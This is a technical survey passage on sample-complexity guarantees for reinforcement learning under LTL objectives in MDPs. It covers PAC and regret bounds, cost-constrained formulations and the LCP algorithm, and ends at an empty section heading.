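Knowing p_min lets the learner lower the upper end. Suppose the agent has circled for a long time in a region with no target. An exit it has not yet found may lead straight to the target, so without further information the upper end has to stay at 1. With p_min, the learner can count how often it has tried each action that stays in the region. Once every count passes the threshold above, it can treat the region as closed and set the region's value to 0.

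The worst-case number of samples is far larger than the number needed for the graph. Palasamudram and colleagues adapt the proof of Ashok and colleagues and arrive at a requirement of

32 r² ln(2/δ′) / (ε² p_min^(2r))

tries for each relevant action, where δ′ is the failure probability allotted to one transition and r is a number of steps after which cutting a run short costs at most ε/4 in success probability. With p_min = 0.1, r = 10 and ε = 0.1, this exceeds 10²⁵. The exponent arises because the proof lets the estimation error grow by a factor of 1/p_min at every step, which is very pessimistic for most environments.

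### How long the agent has to watch

The user can limit the time a run takes to show its long-run behaviour, rather than limiting rarity directly. In 2002, Kearns and Singh used a similar measure for average-reward learning, the ε-return mixing time, which measures how fast a policy's average reward approaches its long-run value. An LTL formula comes without a reward function, so Perez and colleagues define the ε-recurrence time instead.

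Under a deterministic memoryless policy on the product MDP, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps returning to every state. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest number of steps T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T visits every state of one such set twice. For the MDP as a whole, T is the largest value over all deterministic memoryless policies. In the lift example with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000, because a run needs about that many steps to leave the lobby with 95% probability.

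Knowing T lets us judge infinite behaviour from finite runs. To estimate the satisfaction probability of a fixed policy, Perez and colleagues sample runs of length T, build a graph of each run's transitions, and check whether the set of states in which the run has settled is accepting. Stopping the runs at T introduces an error of at most ε. Sampling finitely many runs introduces a second error, and with at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs this is also at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 1,060 runs give an estimate within 0.1 of the true value with probability 0.99.

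Finding a good policy is harder, because the learner has to compare many policies without sampling each one. Perez and colleagues' ω-PAC algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for its current model and runs it for T steps from the initial state. It uses the observed frequencies of an action only after k tries, with k large enough to bring every estimated probability within ε/(|S|T) of its true value. It stops when, according to the model, every action the policy can reach within T steps has been tried at least k times. The returned policy is within 6ε of optimal with high probability, and the number of samples is polynomial in |S|, |A|, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The algorithm must be able to restart, but it doesn't need the graph or a generative model.

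A polynomial bound can still be large. In the lift example, ε/(|S|T) is about 0.0000056. Guaranteeing that accuracy with a general-purpose inequality such as Hoeffding's requires tens of billions of tries, and the resulting policy may still fall short of the optimum by 0.3.

A user who knows p_min but not T can fall back on a lemma of Perez and colleagues,

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

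The proof assumes that a run must follow one particular path through all the states and that each step has the lowest possible probability, so the resulting bound is exponential in the number of states. For the three states of the lift example, the bound is 22 billion, while the true value is about 3,000. For the robot's product of 300 states, the bound has more than 300 digits when p_min = 0.1. ω-PAC is therefore efficient only if the user has a much better estimate of T than p_min provides.

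An engineer may have a bound T from experience, since someone who has watched a robot do its rounds knows roughly how long a round takes. But T has to cover every deterministic memoryless policy, including clearly bad ones. Observation cannot confirm that it does, because a run that has settled permanently looks the same as one that has not yet taken a rare exit.

For reachability, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee gave a PAC guarantee in 2024 based on the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it. Without that restriction, any chance of failure would make the average infinite, because a run that never arrives has no finite distance. With the right lift button, the distance is 1/p presses. A user may know roughly how long success takes without knowing the probability of any single transition. However, an estimate based on past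 successes will be too low if nobody has found the best route.

### What a regret bound adds

PAC guarantees for a returned policy do not limit how badly the agent performs while it learns. Majumdar and colleagues address this with their bound on regret, the total shortfall in satisfaction probability over K episodes. Their main algorithm handles reach-avoid tasks, in which the agent has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden state. Before each episode, it collects all transition probabilities that are compatible with the data so far. For an action with N tries, these are the distributions whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

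√( 8|S| ln(2|A|N/δ) / N ).

The algorithm then picks the most favourable environment in this set and the best policy for it. The agent follows that policy until it reaches the goal or a deadline, returning to the start whenever it enters a forbidden state. The policy is nearly optimal if the chosen environment is close to the real one; otherwise, the episode yields data that rule that environment out.

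The proof depends on the deadline, which in episode k is the number of steps after which, in the favourable environment, the chance of not having reached the goal is at most 1/√k. Episodes that miss the deadline can each add up to 1 to the regret, but with high probability their number grows only like √K, up to logarithmic factors. In the other episodes, the total shortfall is limited by the estimation errors, which shrink as data accumulate. Up to logarithmic factors, regret therefore also grows like √K, and the average shortfall per episode shrinks like 1/√K.

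This algorithm requires p_min even for reach-avoid tasks. It uses p_min to decide when its planning step is accurate enough. The proof also assumes that the learner has identified every state from which the goal is unreachable, which requires knowing the graph. For general LTL, a separate procedure first learns the graph, and the algorithm then treats the AMECs as the goal and all other maximal end components as forbidden.

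Any explicit regret bound needs such an assumption. Suppose a bound depended only on |S|, |A| and δ. A user could run the algorithm until the bound guaranteed an average shortfall of at most εδ, then draw one of the policies at random. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the drawn policy falls short by more than ε would be at most δ. That would be a PAC guarantee of the kind the impossibility theorem excludes.

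The constants are large here too. Majumdar and colleagues call their graph-learning procedure polynomial, but its sample bound divides by p_min^(2|S|). For three states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁸ steps. With a generative model, the counting argument above needs 61 samples for each of the six state-action pairs, or 366 in total. Most of the difference comes from guaranteeing that the agent reaches each state often enough, which is unnecessary with a generative model.

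Majumdar and colleagues tested the reach-avoid algorithm on a grid with 17 states, where each move succeeded with probability 0.9 and hitting a wall ended the episode. Over ten runs with δ = 0.1, the average regret dropped within the first few episodes. The theorem does not guarantee this speed. If no episode lasts longer than 50 steps, the first term of the bound alone stays above K, the most regret any algorithm can have, until about 850 million episodes. On a smaller grid, the algorithm also converged much faster than ω-PAC, which Majumdar and colleagues attribute to ω-PAC waiting for enough samples before it updates its policy. They gave their algorithm the graph in advance, so the experiments do not measure how much data learning it would take.

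### Guessing the minimum probability in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues start from the observation that a learner who does not know p_min can guess it and keep lowering the guess. Their algorithm for reachability works in stages k = 1, 2, 3, …, with three settings:

- p_k = 1/2^k is the guess for the minimum transition probability.
- ε_k = 1/2^k is the permitted error.
- δ_k = 1/2^k is the permitted probability of failure.

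In each stage, the algorithm simulates N_k runs. With a fixed probability μ it chooses a random action, and otherwise it chooses one that looked best in the previous stage. A run ends when the agent reaches the target or appears stuck in a region that the algorithm judges closed. To judge this, the algorithm uses the test with n tries and p_k in place of p_min. It then merges each region judged closed into a single state, computes lower and upper bounds on the values, and extracts a deterministic memoryless policy.

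Suppose that p_min is 0.01 and the best three policies have success probabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.50. In the first six stages, the guess for p_min is too high, so the algorithm may declare a region closed although it has an exit. In stage 7, the guess falls to 1/128, which is below 0.01. From then on, each stage runs an ordinary PAC algorithm with a correct lower bound on p_min. If N_k is large enough, the resulting policy is within ε_k of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ_k.

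The policy becomes exactly optimal because there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. In the example, the best value is 0.90, and the gap between it and the next best is 0.02. The permitted error in stage 7 is about 0.008, so only the policy that achieves 0.90 is close enough. In general, the policy is exactly optimal from the first stage, called K_opt, at which the guess is low enough and the permitted error is smaller than the gap.

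Each later stage can still fail, with probability at most δ_k. Because the bounds δ_k = 1/2^k have a finite sum, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. A constant failure probability of 1% per stage would not give this result. From stage 7 onwards, the bounds add up to 1/64, so the probability that all of those stages produce optimal policies is at least 98%. Palasamudram and colleagues write that someone who knew the relevant parameters could predict the exact stage after which only optimal policies appear. Strictly, that stage is random, and one could instead predict K_opt, after which failures become increasingly unlikely.

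They also derive a lower bound on the gap, for environments with rational transition probabilities in which every policy eventually reaches a final state:

gap ≥ (2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

Each action's transition probabilities can be written with a common denominator, and D is the largest one needed. If all the probabilities are multiples of a tenth, D is 10. For three states, two actions and D = 10, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the permitted error falls below it only in stage 58. The true gap in the original lift example is 1, because one button always eventually succeeds and the other never does.

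This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which doesn't rule out convergence in each environment, only a single stage, fixed in advance, by which the guess is correct in all of them. For example, if a lift button works with probability 0.000001, the guess is correct from stage 20, but if it works with probability 0.000000001, the guess is correct only from stage 30.

The theorem covers reachability, and Palasamudram and colleagues argue that it extends to all of LTL through the usual reduction. A learner still has to discover the graph. It can do this in the limit by lowering its guesses in the same way, but this adds another way for early stages to go wrong.

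The implementation departs from the theorem by replacing the theoretical N_k, which Palasamudram and colleagues call "astronomically large", with a number that grows quadratically with k and linearly with the number of states found so far. It also replaces the test for being stuck with a less demanding heuristic and adds a stopping rule. They ran this version ten times on each of nine verification benchmarks. The policy's success probability settled at a median of stage 2, and at stage 7 on the slowest benchmark, Pacman. The samples needed ranged from 55 to about 569 million. On the largest model, with 27,766 states, the algorithm found an optimal policy after seeing only 3.9% of the states.

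These results suggest that good policies appear long before the theory guarantees them. The Zeroconf benchmark is uninformative because its best success probability is 0, so every policy is optimal. More importantly, the experimenters could compare each policy with the known optimum, but a user in an unknown environment has only the computed bounds. In the dining philosophers benchmark, these bounds began to converge around stage 16, although the policy had settled at stage 2.

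### Which assumptions a user can check

| What the user has to know | What it guarantees | Whether the user can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities | PAC bounds for reachability and LTL; regret growing like √K, up to logarithmic factors | Yes, if the user wrote the simulator or designed the source of randomness. Otherwise data can refute the bound but not confirm it. |
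| The transition graph and a time horizon | A PAC bound that grows with the horizon | The graph sometimes follows from the design. Data can reveal a missing transition but cannot show that none is missing. |
| The ε-recurrence time | A PAC bound for LTL, polynomial in that time | Rarely. It has to hold for every deterministic memoryless policy, and a bound derived from p_min is usually too large to use. |
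| The expected conditional distance | A PAC bound for reachability | Only roughly, from experience of how long success takes. |
| Nothing about the probabilities | For reachability, only finitely many stages with a non-optimal policy | There is nothing to check, but the user cannot tell when the policy has become optimal. |

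## What it means to minimise cost under an LTL constraint

The algorithms described so far only maximise the satisfaction probability. A designer usually also cares which of the satisfying policies the agent follows. For example, a robot can walk between the office and the coffee room forever by a short route or a long one, and both satisfy the formula. LTL-constrained policy optimisation therefore adds a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Researchers use this name or similar ones for several different problems, and a guarantee for one need not hold for another.

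### Four problems with similar names

Let C(π) be the expected cost of a policy π, and V(π) its satisfaction probability as before.

- Satisfaction first: minimise C(π) among the policies with V(π) = V_max. Voloshin and colleagues pose the problem this way. So do Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, except that they maximise a reward.
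- Threshold: minimise C(π) subject to V(π) ≥ θ, where the designer chooses θ. Křetínský (2021), in *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis*, solves this problem for long-run average reward.
- Weighted sum: minimise C(π) + w(1 − V(π)), where the weight w is the price of a violation.
- Violation budget: minimise C(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d, where D(π) is the expected total of the penalties that an automaton charges for violations. This is a constrained MDP, an MDP with a second cost and a limit on its expected value. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) is an example.

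Suppose a robot has to carry one parcel across a building without ever entering the stairwell, and can choose among three routes. One crosses the landing, where the robot rarely slips into the stairwell but needs 20 steps to get out if it does. Another is a short cut, where it often clips a corner of the stairwell for a single step each time.

| Route | Cost | Probability of keeping the rule | Expected steps in the stairwell |
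|---|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Landing | 6 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| Short cut | 2 | 0.60 | 0.4 |

Under satisfaction first, the robot takes the long corridor. It would do so even if the corridor cost 10,000, because no saving can make up for any loss of satisfaction probability.

With a threshold of 0.95, the landing is safer than required, so the policy with the lowest expected cost takes the short cut on about 8% of trips, chosen at random, and the landing on the rest. This policy satisfies the rule with probability exactly 0.95 and lowers the expected cost from 6 to about 5.7.

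With a weighted sum, the short cut is best when w is below about 10.5, the landing when w is between about 10.5 and 200, and the corridor when w is above 200. No weight makes the 8% mixture the only optimum, because when the landing and the short cut tie, all their mixtures tie as well.

With a violation budget of 0.4 steps, the robot always takes the short cut. With a budget of 0.2, it chooses at random between the corridor and the short cut. It never uses the landing, even though it would break the rule only a twentieth as often there as on the short cut, because the landing costs more and has the same expected number of steps in the stairwell.

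The last result depends on how the automaton assigns costs. If it assigns a cost of 1 to only the first violation, D(π) equals 1 − V(π), so a budget on D(π) is equivalent to a threshold on V(π). The cost function in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead counts every step at which an "always" rule fails. Voloshin and colleagues object that constrained MDPs limit violations only in expectation, and that their thresholds are hard to set and interpret. The first objection also applies to any satisfaction-probability threshold below 1, which allows some runs to break the rule. A more basic limitation is that *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* defines each constraint by a set of prohibited finite trajectories, so a budget of this kind cannot enforce a recurrence task such as the robot's rounds between office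 and coffee room.

One would expect a large enough weight to turn the weighted sum into satisfaction first. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this in which a surrogate reward, paid at accepting states, replaces V(π). They assume a gap: every policy that misses the maximum surrogate value misses it by more than some ε > 0. If the ordinary reward lies between R_min and R_max at each step and has discount factor γ, any weight above

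(R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

is enough. Two policies can differ by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) in ordinary reward, and with such a weight, missing the maximum always loses more than that. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the weight has to exceed 5,000. Users rarely know ε, so Shah and colleagues treat the weight as a setting to tune.

The gap assumption is also demanding, because a gap between routes can disappear once the robot may randomise. The three routes have a gap of 0.02 in satisfaction probability, but a robot that takes the landing once in a million trips, and otherwise the corridor, falls short of the maximum by only 0.00000002. Shah and colleagues describe the assumption as sufficient but not necessary, and it is not necessary here. Weights above 200 still lead to the corridor, because the weighted cost of a mixture is the average of the weighted costs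 of its routes.

### Safe Delivery, or why the rule does not fit into the cost

Voloshin and colleagues use an example called Safe Delivery to argue against replacing the constraint with costs chosen to encourage good behaviour. One computer must send a packet to another while satisfying the rule G safe. Under policy 1, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on, so the packet arrives but the rule is satisfied with probability 0. Under policy 2, a hacker steals the packet with probability p and otherwise it arrives untouched, so the rule is satisfied with probability 1 − p.

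Let the system pay R at every step once the packet has arrived, and S at every step once it has been stolen. The long-run average costs are

g₁ = R and g₂ = pS + (1 − p)R.

Policy 2 is cheaper only if pS < pR, which means that receipt must cost more than theft (S < R). With the natural choice of R = 1 and S = 10, and with p = 0.1, policy 1 costs 1 and policy 2 costs 1.9, so a sender that minimises cost lets the hacker read everything. Swapping R and S makes policy 2 cheaper than policy 1, at 9.1 against 10, but a third policy under which the hacker always steals the packet would then cost only 1. Under satisfaction first, the sender chooses policy 2 whatever R and S are.

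The example depends on "received" being a single state, whether or not somebody has read the packet, and on the long-run average ignoring any one-off cost for passing through the hacker's machine. If the designer splits that state into "received unread" and "received after reading", and assigns a cost of 0 to the former and 1 to every violation, policy 1 has a cost of 1 and policy 2 a cost of p, which ranks them correctly. The product MDP makes this split automatically. Safe Delivery is therefore evidence against assigning costs to the original states, which omit the agent's history, but not against numerical costs in general.

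### Which runs the cost counts

Voloshin and colleagues divide the cost into two parts. J(π) is the expected total cost until the run settles into its long-run behaviour, and g(π) is the expected average cost per step after that. The agent minimises J(π) + λg(π), where λ ≥ 0 is the weight on the long-run cost. Both expectations cover only the runs that satisfy the formula, so in Safe Delivery S disappears from the problem and policy 2 has g = R.

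Leaving failed runs out of the cost keeps the costs assigned to failure from affecting a comparison between policies that fail equally often. Otherwise, setting a low cost for one way of failing would steer the agent towards it. The drawback is that a robot that has fallen into the basement can run its motors at full power forever without raising J + λg. If the designer pays for the electricity, J + λg understates the bill whenever V_max is below 1.

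Counting cost only over successful runs is safe only if the policy must first maximise the probability of satisfying the LTL formula. Suppose half of all deliveries cost 1, and the other half meet a locked door and cost 9. A robot that always finishes has an average cost of 5 per successful delivery. A robot that gives up at locked doors has an average of 1, because its expensive runs no longer count. Maximising satisfaction first rules this out, since giving up halves the satisfaction probability, but requiring only a probability of at least 0.5 would allow it. Shah and colleagues take the expected reward over all runs, so a theorem about their objective does not transfer directly to the objective of Voloshin and colleagues.

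### Whether a cheapest policy exists

Even with the problem fixed, there may be no best policy. Voloshin and colleagues give an example inside a single accepting maximal end component (AMEC). The agent moves from state u to state v at a cost of 4. From v it can return to u at a cost of 4, or go to the accepting state and then back to u at a cost of 7 for each move. The short loop costs 4 per step but never reaches the accepting state, while the long loop reaches it at an average cost of (7 + 7 + 4)/3 = 6 per step.

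A policy that tosses a fair coin at v satisfies the formula with probability 1. Voloshin and colleagues put its cost at 5, the mean of 4 and 6. The long loop takes more steps, however, and weighting the loops by their length gives 13/2.5 = 5.2. The difference doesn't affect their argument, which is that a biased coin does better. A round of the long loop costs 18, which is 6 more than three steps at a cost of 4. The long-run average is therefore

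4 + 6f,

where f is the fraction of steps that the agent spends in the accepting state. If the agent chooses the long loop with probability η each time it is at v, f is η/(2 + η). The cost is about 4.03 for η = 0.01 and 4.003 for η = 0.001, and the satisfaction probability is 1 in both cases. At η = 0 the cost is exactly 4, but the satisfaction probability drops to 0. The costs of satisfying policies come arbitrarily close to 4, and no memoryless policy attains it.

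Adding finite memory doesn't help. A finite-memory policy turns a finite MDP into a finite Markov chain, where any state the agent keeps returning to takes up a positive fraction of its time. So f stays above zero.

Unbounded memory does help, because it lets the agent count ever larger numbers of short loops between long ones. The agent takes the short loop once and then the long loop, the short loop twice and then the long loop, the short loop three times and then the long loop, and so on. It visits the accepting state infinitely often, but ever more rarely. After a million steps it has made about 1,000 visits and its average cost is 4.006. In the limit the average is exactly 4.

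If the cost is discounted instead of averaged, no satisfying policy is optimal, even with unbounded memory. Each visit now adds a positive amount to the total, however late it comes. By postponing its first visit, the agent can bring the total arbitrarily close to the total for never visiting, but every satisfying policy stays above it. Shah and colleagues, whose rewards are discounted, conclude that when no policy attains the maximum surrogate value, optimisation keeps favouring the surrogate over the ordinary reward as the weight grows. In the AMEC example, by contrast, every memoryless policy with η > 0 attains the maximum surrogate value and the policy with η = 0 gets nothing, so the gap assumption holds among these policies. Even so, none of them is optimal for the constrained problem or for the weighted sum with any positive weight. The theorem about large weights therefore holds only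 vacuously here, because the solution it describes doesn't exist.

Verification researchers had seen the same phenomenon earlier in work on mean-payoff parity objectives, which combine a long-run average reward (the mean payoff) with a parity condition. A parity condition gives each state a number and requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. It can express every LTL formula once the automaton is part of the state, and the Büchi condition is the special case where accepting states get 0 and all others get 1. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) describes how a strategy in two-player games can repeat a profitable cycle for longer and longer while still visiting the required states infinitely often.

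*Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) shows how much memory an agent in an MDP needs to meet both requirements with probability 1. It needs infinite memory in general for a mean payoff of at least ν, but finite memory is enough for a mean payoff strictly above ν. In the AMEC example, keeping the average cost at or below 4 requires unbounded counting, but keeping it below 4.01 does not. In both cases, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable strategy exists. The proof combines two simple strategies, one that takes a shortest path to the required state and one that maximises the average payoff.

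*Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (2010) shows that, in a single end component, if some deterministic finite-memory policy is optimal, then some deterministic memoryless policy is too. The AMEC example has only two deterministic memoryless policies, and neither is optimal, because the short loop violates the formula and the long loop costs 6. Therefore no deterministic finite-memory policy is optimal.

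A cost of 4.003 instead of 4 is acceptable in practice, and LCP, the learning algorithm of Voloshin and colleagues, returns a slightly randomised policy of this kind. The more practical concern is that the agent visits the accepting state less often as η shrinks and its cost approaches 4. With η = 0.001, it visits about once in 2,000 steps. If the accepting state stands for a delivered coffee, the lowest-cost policies almost never deliver. The formula permits this because it sets no deadline. Voloshin and colleagues suggest adding explicit time limits to the formula or choosing a cost that favours quick and repeated visits.

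### What can be computed when the model is known

If the transition probabilities P are known, linear programming solves the average-cost versions of these problems. The variables are x(s, a), the long-run fraction of steps in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Together they form an occupancy measure. Inside a single end component, the program is to minimise

Σ c(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to x(s, a) ≥ 0, Σ x(s, a) = 1 and, for every state s′,

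Σ_a x(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s, a, s′) x(s, a).

Under the last condition, the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. The objective and all the conditions are linear in x, although the average cost is not linear in the policy's action probabilities. To recover a policy from x, one normally lets the agent choose action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σ_b x(s, b).

An MDP with several end components needs a second set of variables to connect the long-run behaviour with the initial state. In *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020), these variables track how often the agent passes through the states that it eventually leaves for good. The LTL threshold then becomes a linear constraint on the product MDP: the total of x over all AMECs, which is the probability that the run settles in one of them, must be at least θ. Křetínský shows that a single linear program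 can combine a reward, an LTL formula with a required probability, and limits on how often the agent visits given states. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and the LDBA. If the user first computes V_max and sets θ equal to it, the same program also covers the case where satisfaction takes priority over cost and the cost is averaged over all runs.

For the AMEC example, the program returns a cost of 4, with half of the occupancy on each step of the short loop and none on the accepting state. This is a correct lower limit, but the usual recipe for recovering a policy gives an agent that circles in the short loop and violates the formula. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that implements Křetínský's method and offers a way to avoid this. The user states a required average reward and a number N, the largest acceptable average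 number of steps between visits to an accepting state, and the tool computes how far the reward requirement must be relaxed. In the AMEC example, one visit every 100 steps means f = 0.01 and a cost of 4.06, so a required cost of 4 must be relaxed by 0.06.

Bals and colleagues timed the tool on grids with random labels, a threshold of 0.5 and limits on how often the agent visits some squares. For G ¬b ∧ GF a with a reward to maximise, the tool took about 10 seconds on a 64 × 64 grid and 128 seconds on a 128 × 128 grid. The slowest formula, F a ∧ F b ∧ F c, took almost 15 minutes on the larger grid. A desktop computer can therefore solve problems with many thousands of states, provided that someone can write down P.

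Thresholds can also be set for several formulas at once. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives each formula its own required probability and approximates the whole trade-off curve between these probabilities in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. A designer can use the curve to see how raising one threshold would limit the others before choosing them.

Measuring cost per cycle instead of per step removes the reward for delay. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) considers formulas of the form GF π ∧ ψ, where π is a proposition such as "data uploaded" and ψ is any LTL formula. Among the policies that satisfy the whole formula with probability 1, it minimises the average cost per cycle, where a cycle runs from one occurrence of π to the next. In the AMEC example, let π mark the accepting state. The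 long loop then costs 18 per cycle, and each short loop added to a cycle costs another 8. An optimal policy therefore exists, which always takes the long loop and needs neither randomness nor memory. Visiting the accepting state ever more rarely, which achieved an average cost of 4 per step, now gives an infinite average cost per cycle.

Ding and colleagues compute policies by dynamic programming, which finds the optimum only under restrictions they call heavy, and a suboptimal policy otherwise. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013) describes the existing solutions as suboptimal and presents an algorithm for the optimal cost per cycle. However, cost per cycle only discourages delay in reaching π. If ψ also requires the robot to visit a charging station infinitely often, each detour to the charger raises the cost of some cycle, so the robot again lowers its cost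 by charging ever more rarely.

All of these computations need exact probabilities, and putting satisfaction first is especially sensitive to errors. Suppose two routes both keep the rule with probability 0.98, but a learner estimates 0.981 for one and 0.979 for the other. The learner takes the route with the higher estimate, even if it costs ten times as much. Voloshin and colleagues therefore require the learner to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε_φ of the best satisfaction probability and within ε_V of the best cost, where the cost is (J + λg) multiplied by the satisfaction probability.

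## Model-based algorithms with proofs for both satisfaction and cost

Voloshin and colleagues prove that their algorithm, LTL Constrained Planning (LCP), needs only a finite number of samples to keep both the satisfaction probability and the cost within chosen errors. LCP works on the product MDP and is model-based, meaning it estimates the transition probabilities from samples and then plans with the estimates. The user provides a generative model, the errors ε_φ and ε_V, the failure probability δ, and a lower bound β on every non-zero transition probability.

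### How LCP constructs a policy

For each action in each state, LCP counts how often each next state occurs. After n samples, each true probability lies within a margin of the observed frequency, and the margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n. As in the algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues, the environments that fit the data form a set of plausible models, which contains the true environment throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ.

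The subroutine FindAMEC learns the transition graph. It samples every action in every state

(5/β) · ln( 100|S|²|A| / (β²δ) )

times and treats any transition that has not occurred by then as impossible. For 20 states, four actions, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this is 945 samples per state-action pair, about eleven times as many as the simple counting argument for learning a graph requires. The number still grows only like 1/β, up to logarithmic factors. The margin depends on the variance of the observations, which is zero for a transition that never occurs, and in that case the margin shrinks like 1/n. A standard graph algorithm then computes the maximal end components, and FindAMEC keeps those with an accepting state.

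PlanRecurrent looks for the lowest average cost per step inside each AMEC. It starts with a value v(s) of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies the update

v(s) ← min over allowed actions a of [ c(s, a) + min over plausible p of Σ p(s′)v(s′) ].

After each round, the algorithm subtracts the value of one fixed state from all values to keep them bounded. The inner minimum makes the method optimistic because it uses the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow. To find them, the algorithm ranks the possible next states by value, where a higher value means a higher cost, and shifts as much probability as the margins permit from the highest-ranked states to the lowest. Eventually, every state's value rises by almost the same amount in each round, and this amount is the average cost per step.

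The longer the agent's starting state affects where it is later, the more accurate the estimated probabilities have to be. PlanRecurrent measures this effect with the coefficient of ergodicity Δ, which compares where the agent is likely to be one or more steps later from different starting states. Δ is 0 if the starting state makes no difference and 1 if two starting states lead to entirely different states. When Δ is close to 1, small errors in the probabilities can produce a large error in the average cost. The relevant Δ is unknown in advance, so the algorithm halves its permitted estimation error, takes more samples and plans again until the error is small enough for the Δ it has computed.

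The lowest-cost actions may lead the agent round a loop that misses the accepting state. LCP therefore follows the computed policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks uniformly among the allowed actions, so the agent keeps returning to every state of the AMEC, including the accepting one. In the two-loop example from the previous section, η = 0.01 gives an average cost of about 4.015. A lemma shows that a small enough η brings the cost as close to the optimum as the user wants. If the graph is correct, an agent inside the AMEC satisfies the formula with probability 1, and errors in the estimated probabilities affect only the cost.

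PlanTransient plans the route to the AMECs as a stochastic shortest-path problem, in which an agent minimises its expected total cost until it reaches a target. Arriving in the i-th AMEC adds a final cost of λgᵢ, where gᵢ is the average cost that PlanRecurrent found there. The update is the same as before, except that no value may exceed a cap of B/ε_φ, where B is an upper bound on J + λg for every policy. Without the cap, any state with an unavoidable risk of getting stuck would have an infinite value, because the cost after getting stuck never stops accumulating. With it, a policy that reaches the AMECs with probability p has a value of about

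p(J + λg) + (1 − p)B/ε_φ.

This is a weighted sum of cost and failure, with a penalty of B/ε_φ for failing. If a policy's satisfaction probability p is more than ε_φ below the maximum, its penalty is higher by more than B, which is more than it could save in cost. The policy with the lowest value therefore has a satisfaction probability within ε_φ of the maximum.

LCP switches from the transient policy to the recurrent policy as soon as the agent enters an AMEC, which can keep it from reaching a better one. Suppose a robot can do its rounds in a first building at a cost of 5 per step, or walk through it to a second building where the rounds cost 1 per step. PlanTransient treats both buildings as targets, so the robot stays in the first. In an appendix, Voloshin and colleagues correct this by running PlanTransient once for every non-empty set of AMECs and keeping the best result. The order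 of the sample bound stays the same, but ten AMECs require solving 1,023 planning problems. The cost guarantee holds only with this version or under the assumption that no AMEC blocks the way to a better one.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.1 of Voloshin and colleagues gives the number of samples that LCP needs for each state-action pair:

n = Õ( 1/β + (1/ε_V²) · [ |S|²B⁴ / (c_min² ε_φ⁴) + λ² Σᵢ |Eᵢ|²c_max² / (1 − Δᵢ)² ] ).

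With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy's satisfaction probability is within ε_φ of V_max, and its cost, again weighted by the satisfaction probability, is within ε_V of the optimum. If no lowest-cost satisfying policy exists, the optimum has to mean the lower limit that the costs of satisfying policies can approach.

- Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on δ.
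- β is the lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities.
- |S| is the number of states in the product MDP, and |Eᵢ| is the number in the i-th AMEC.
- B is the upper bound on J + λg that sets the cap.
- c_min and c_max are the lowest and highest costs of a single action.
- λ is the weight of the long-run average cost relative to the cost of getting there.
- Δᵢ is the largest coefficient of ergodicity among the slightly randomised policies in the i-th AMEC.

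One example has 20 product states, B = 10, both errors equal to 0.1, β = 0.1, λ = 1, a cost of 1 for every action, and a single AMEC with 10 states and Δ = 0.9.

| Task | Term in the bound | Samples per pair, before constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the graph | 1/β | 10 |
| Planning inside the AMEC | λ²\|E\|²c_max² / (ε_V²(1 − Δ)²) | 1,000,000 |
| Planning the route to the AMEC | \|S\|²B⁴ / (ε_V² c_min² ε_φ⁴) | 4 × 10¹² |

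With four actions there are 80 state-action pairs, so a simulator that produces a million samples per second would need ten years. Including the constants and logarithms from the appendix raises the number of samples for the route to roughly 10¹⁸ per pair.

The high powers come from the cap of B/ε_φ on the value. Since every step has a cost of at least c_min, a route can take up to B/(ε_φc_min) steps on average, and at each step an error in the transition probabilities can distort the value by up to B/ε_φ. The total distortion therefore grows with the square of B/ε_φ. The number of samples grows with the square of the accuracy required, so halving ε_φ alone multiplies this term by 16.

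Voloshin and colleagues consider their bound loose. They note that it grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, while the best known bound for discounted rewards with a generative model grows with the third. They expect that a more careful proof could reduce the fourth power to the third, and that the factor |S|² disappears in environments where each action has few likely outcomes. With both improvements, the 4 × 10¹² in the example would fall to about 10⁸.

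But the example also assumes a very favourable B. The only value that the paper derives from β is

B = c_max · ( (β^(−|S|) − 1)/(1 − β) + λ ).

It covers the worst case, a chain of states in which each step either advances with probability β or sends the agent back to the start. For 20 states and β = 0.1, B is about 10²⁰, and the term for the route rises to about 6 × 10⁸⁸. Voloshin and colleagues suggest estimating B from the learned model instead, and write that a large value is enough in practice. If the chosen value is too small, the penalty for failing may no longer outweigh the savings in cost, and the user could not tell this from LCP's output.

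### What the user has to supply

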